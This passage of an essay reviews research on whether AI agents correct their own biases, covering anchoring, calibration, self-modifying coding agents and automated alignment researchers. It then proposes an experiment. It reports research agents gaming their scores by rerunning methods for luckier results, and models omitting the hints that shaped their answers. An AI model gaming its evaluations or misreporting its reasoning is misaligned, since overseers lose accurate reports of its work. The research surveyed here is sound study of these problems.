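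Other studies have mixed results on whether more capable models are less susceptible to anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations in which models playing sellers tried to anchor the price, and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models by Huang and colleagues that found the same for larger models and reasoning models. But it also cites Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

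Part of the difficulty is that an anchor may contain information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* therefore presents the same numbers as coming from either a random generator or a reliable source. A model should ignore a number from the random generator but move its estimate towards one from the reliable source. In a negotiation, an opening price may also be a clue to what the seller will accept, so a buyer that ignored it would not necessarily do better.

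There is less evidence about base-rate neglect, the tendency to overlook how common something is. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives 89 false alarms. Someone who tests positive has a 9 in 98 chance of being ill, or about 9%, but people often give a much higher figure. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites earlier work in which both people and language models made fewer such errors when they saw counts, as above, instead of percentages. Neither finding shows whether the bias declines in more capable models.

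### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If an agent uses its confidence to decide when to check its work, overconfidence is a goal-relative error because the agent will check too rarely.

Further training by developers can make a model's calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the problem to a small set of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is right. Changing only ten components improved calibration considerably. The study suggests that further training may strengthen this mechanism, but it didn't compare models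 from before and after that training.

Training can also help. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites evidence that reasoning-trained models are better calibrated. In its own experiment, researchers asked a model each question several times, measured its confidence by the consistency of its answers, and trained it to report that figure. The model became better calibrated and began to check its own work, though no training examples showed it how.

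Rewarding models for accurate confidence isn't always enough to make them well calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept using a narrow range of confidence values even when training penalised them for poor calibration. Because they rarely tried other values, they had little chance to learn that those would bring more reward. The dogmatic restaurant-goer stays with its usual restaurant for the same reason. An additional round of training that taught the models to give low confidence to wrong answers improved results with all five reward methods tested.

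In each case, developers decided that calibration mattered and changed the model. The results show that training can correct overconfidence, but not that an overconfident model would choose to correct itself.

### Blaming circumstances for one's own failures

People often blame circumstances for their own failures and other people's character for theirs. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) tested language models for the same pattern. The researchers generated 200 records of failed tasks, deliberately leaving the cause ambiguous. Half involved a person and an AI agent, and half involved two agents. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time had to blame either the agent or something external.

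On the records that involved a person, GPT-5.1 showed the human pattern only 5% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-5 and 29% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, and a model that always blames the agent can't show the asymmetry, so its low rate may not reflect better judgement.

When both parties were agents, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 each showed the human pattern in 23% of cases. GPT-5.1 showed the reverse pattern in 3% of cases and GPT-5 in 10%. A model that was simply inconsistent would show both patterns about equally often, so GPT-5.1 seems to have favoured its assigned role more systematically than GPT-5 did. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not remove such biases. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but six models from different families are a small basis for a general claim about scale.

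They then trained Qwen3-4B to reduce the bias. GPT-5.1 wrote training examples that began with a defensive or critical reaction, argued against it, and reached a verdict based on the evidence. Further training rewarded the model for using this format, blaming the right cause and answering the original question correctly. The human pattern fell from 22.7% to 5.4% on financial questions and from 22.2% to 10.2% on database questions. Asking the untrained model to follow the same three steps reduced it only to 14.1% and 15.6%, respectively.

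When the researchers removed the reward for blaming the right cause, the figures rose from 5.4% to 16.8% and from 10.2% to 27.2%. The model also answered fewer of the original questions correctly, so the bias apparently hurt its performance. Rewarding correct answers had not been enough to remove the bias; someone had to identify it and reward its correction. An agent that examined its own failures might do this for itself, but ordinary pressure to succeed at a task can leave a damaging bias in place.

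### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model's errors may not follow any consistent pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent errors are by dividing them into squared bias and variance. "Bias" here has the statistical meaning used earlier, being wrong on average, so it includes errors caused by ignorance as well as by anchoring or prejudice.

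Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 14 scores 0, because its error is the same every time. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half scores 1, because its average answer is right.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern did not arise only because hard questions take longer.

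The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less systematic on the hardest questions, although this second trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall in both cases. Total error can fall while errors become less systematic if squared bias shrinks proportionally more than variance. For example, if squared bias fell from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, total error would fall from 18 to 4, but the share due to variance would rise from 50% to 75%.

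If systematic error falls faster than inconsistency on hard tasks, the result is compatible with the convergent rationality thesis. But any such improvement came from the developers' training, not from the models correcting themselves. Under the thesis, a capable agent also has reason to reduce inconsistency, since that harms its goal too. One way is to average several attempts, which in an experiment with o4-mini divided the variance by the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging three attempts would cut the larger model's error from 4 to 2, but no amount of averaging would take it below 1. Averaging is often impossible for actions, since an agent usually can't undo a payment and try again.

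Hägele and colleagues expect failures by advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the self-correction argument applies less well to these systems, because it assumes an agent that pursues a goal consistently. But their main measurements come from tasks with known right answers. They also warn that if developers specify the training objective badly, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

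### What models know about their own tendencies

An agent has to recognise a bias before it can deliberately correct it. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether language models know things about themselves that an observer doesn't. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

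This suggests that a model could detect a tendency it acquired in training without being told about it. But people chose which behaviours the models should predict and trained them to make those predictions. A model that correctly predicts it will accept a gamble may still rate accepting as the right decision.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers less than half the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions also changed with applicants' race and gender, while its stated reasons mentioned neither. An agent would probably learn more about its biases by checking a record of its results than by asking itself why it made each decision.

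### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some coding agents already use such records to change themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent examined logs of its performance on a programming benchmark, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The system tested the resulting agent on the benchmark and repeated the process 80 times, building each new agent from one chosen from an archive of earlier agents.

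The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files, better handling of long inputs, and a way for the agent to review its own work. A comparison system that always used the original agent to write the changes did worse, so some of the improvement came from self-modification itself.

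Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, because proving that a change is beneficial is impossible in practice. Their work supports part of Omohundro's account, since an agent that can inspect its failures can make lasting improvements to its own code. Getting better at coding also helps the agent make further changes, because modifying itself is a coding task.

But Zhang and colleagues supplied the goal. They chose the benchmarks, instructed the agents to improve, and fixed the rule for choosing parents, which favoured agents with high scores and few descendants. The archive kept even poor performers, as long as they could still edit code, because a bad design might lead to a good one later. This process resembles natural selection more than a single agent protecting and improving itself.

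The agents also couldn't change the language model they ran on. If the model was overconfident, an agent could add a step that checked the model's answers, but the model would still be overconfident. The benchmarks rewarded working code, so the agents had no evident reason to correct a bias that didn't affect whether the code worked.

Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An agent that can edit this procedure still needs a measure of success to tell good edits from bad ones, and that measure determines which of the agent's features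 count as faults.

### AI researchers that correct other models

AI agents can also correct biases that people have asked them to find in other models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias, among other failures, with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a larger system on ten failures. These included answering confidently when the model doesn't know, and social bias, which they defined as letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes about them.

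For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. The score on each benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so a model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, had closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across several benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This prevented them from fixing one aspect of a failure and ignoring the rest.

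The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so the optimiser's curse makes it somewhat too high.

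Chen and colleagues rejected correction methods that clearly reduced general ability, but instruction-following scores still fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The models passed the check because its sample was too small to distinguish these declines reliably from chance. An agent considering retraining itself would have to count such damage as part of R, the expected loss from a botched change.

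The agents also sometimes tried to raise their scores in ways that defeated the purpose of scoring. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier result. An agent whose goal is a high score has a reason to find and remove only the biases that the score measures.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% in a simulated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. The experiment resembles an AI system improving its successor, but Sonnet was following instructions to fix another model's faults, which people had listed. The result is therefore better evidence of how well AI systems can correct biases than of whether they would choose to correct their own.

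### A direct test

None of these experiments lets a model decide which of its own faults to correct for the sake of its goal. To test this directly, researchers could train a model to overstate the chance of winning a gamble by 0.15, then tell it to earn as many points as possible. The model would have a file of notes that it reads at the start of every session. After 200 trial gambles, it would see its record and could give up some points to edit the file. The researchers would not mention bias or suggest that it change anything.

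With the gambles described earlier, the model loses an average of 2.25 points per gamble because of this bias. The researchers could vary the number of gambles remaining, the harm the bias does and the fee, as the table shows.

| Gambles still to come | Total loss from the bias | Fee for editing the notes | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,250 | 500 | Correct the bias |
| 100 | 225 | 500 | Leave it |
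| 1,000, all with a true chance above 0.5 | 0 | 500 | Leave it |
| 1,000 | 2,250 | 3,000 | Leave it |

The researchers would have to tell the model which kinds of gamble to expect. They could then run each condition 50 times. If the model corrected the bias in 40 runs of the first condition and 10 runs of the second, the difference would be 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. That would be strong evidence that the model was responding to how much it stood to gain. If it corrected the bias equally often in all four conditions, it would probably be following a general habit of fixing mistakes.

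To check whether the change lasted, the researchers could delete the conversation and start a new session with only the notes. If the model became accurate during the first session but was overconfident again in the next, it had only compensated for the bias temporarily, without removing it. They should also include a model without the planted bias to measure how often models make unnecessary corrections.

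A model might leave the bias uncorrected only because it isn't trying to earn points or doesn't understand the trade. To check for this, the researchers could also offer it an outside forecasting service with the same fee and benefit. If the model bought the service but refused an equally good edit to its own notes, that would be evidence against the prediction. Refusing both would be evidence only that it wasn't pursuing points effectively.

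Social biases need a further comparison, because developers already train models to avoid them. The researchers could train a hiring model to underrate applicants from one group by 10 units, then make two copies. One copy would earn points for the output of the people it hired, and the other for ratings by managers who shared the bias. If the argument is right, the first copy would correct the bias and the second would keep it. If both corrected it, the model's goal probably includes some idea of fairness as well as points. That result would not show that a goal such as profit or high ratings gives an agent reason to be fair.

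Repeating the test on models of different sizes would also test the convergent rationality thesis. If the thesis is right, more capable models should be better at telling which biases are worth correcting, not just edit themselves more often. A harder version of the test could let the model choose examples for its own retraining, with a known risk of side effects. If the arguments about risk are right, a capable model would use notes when they were enough and retrain itself only when the expected gain was large.
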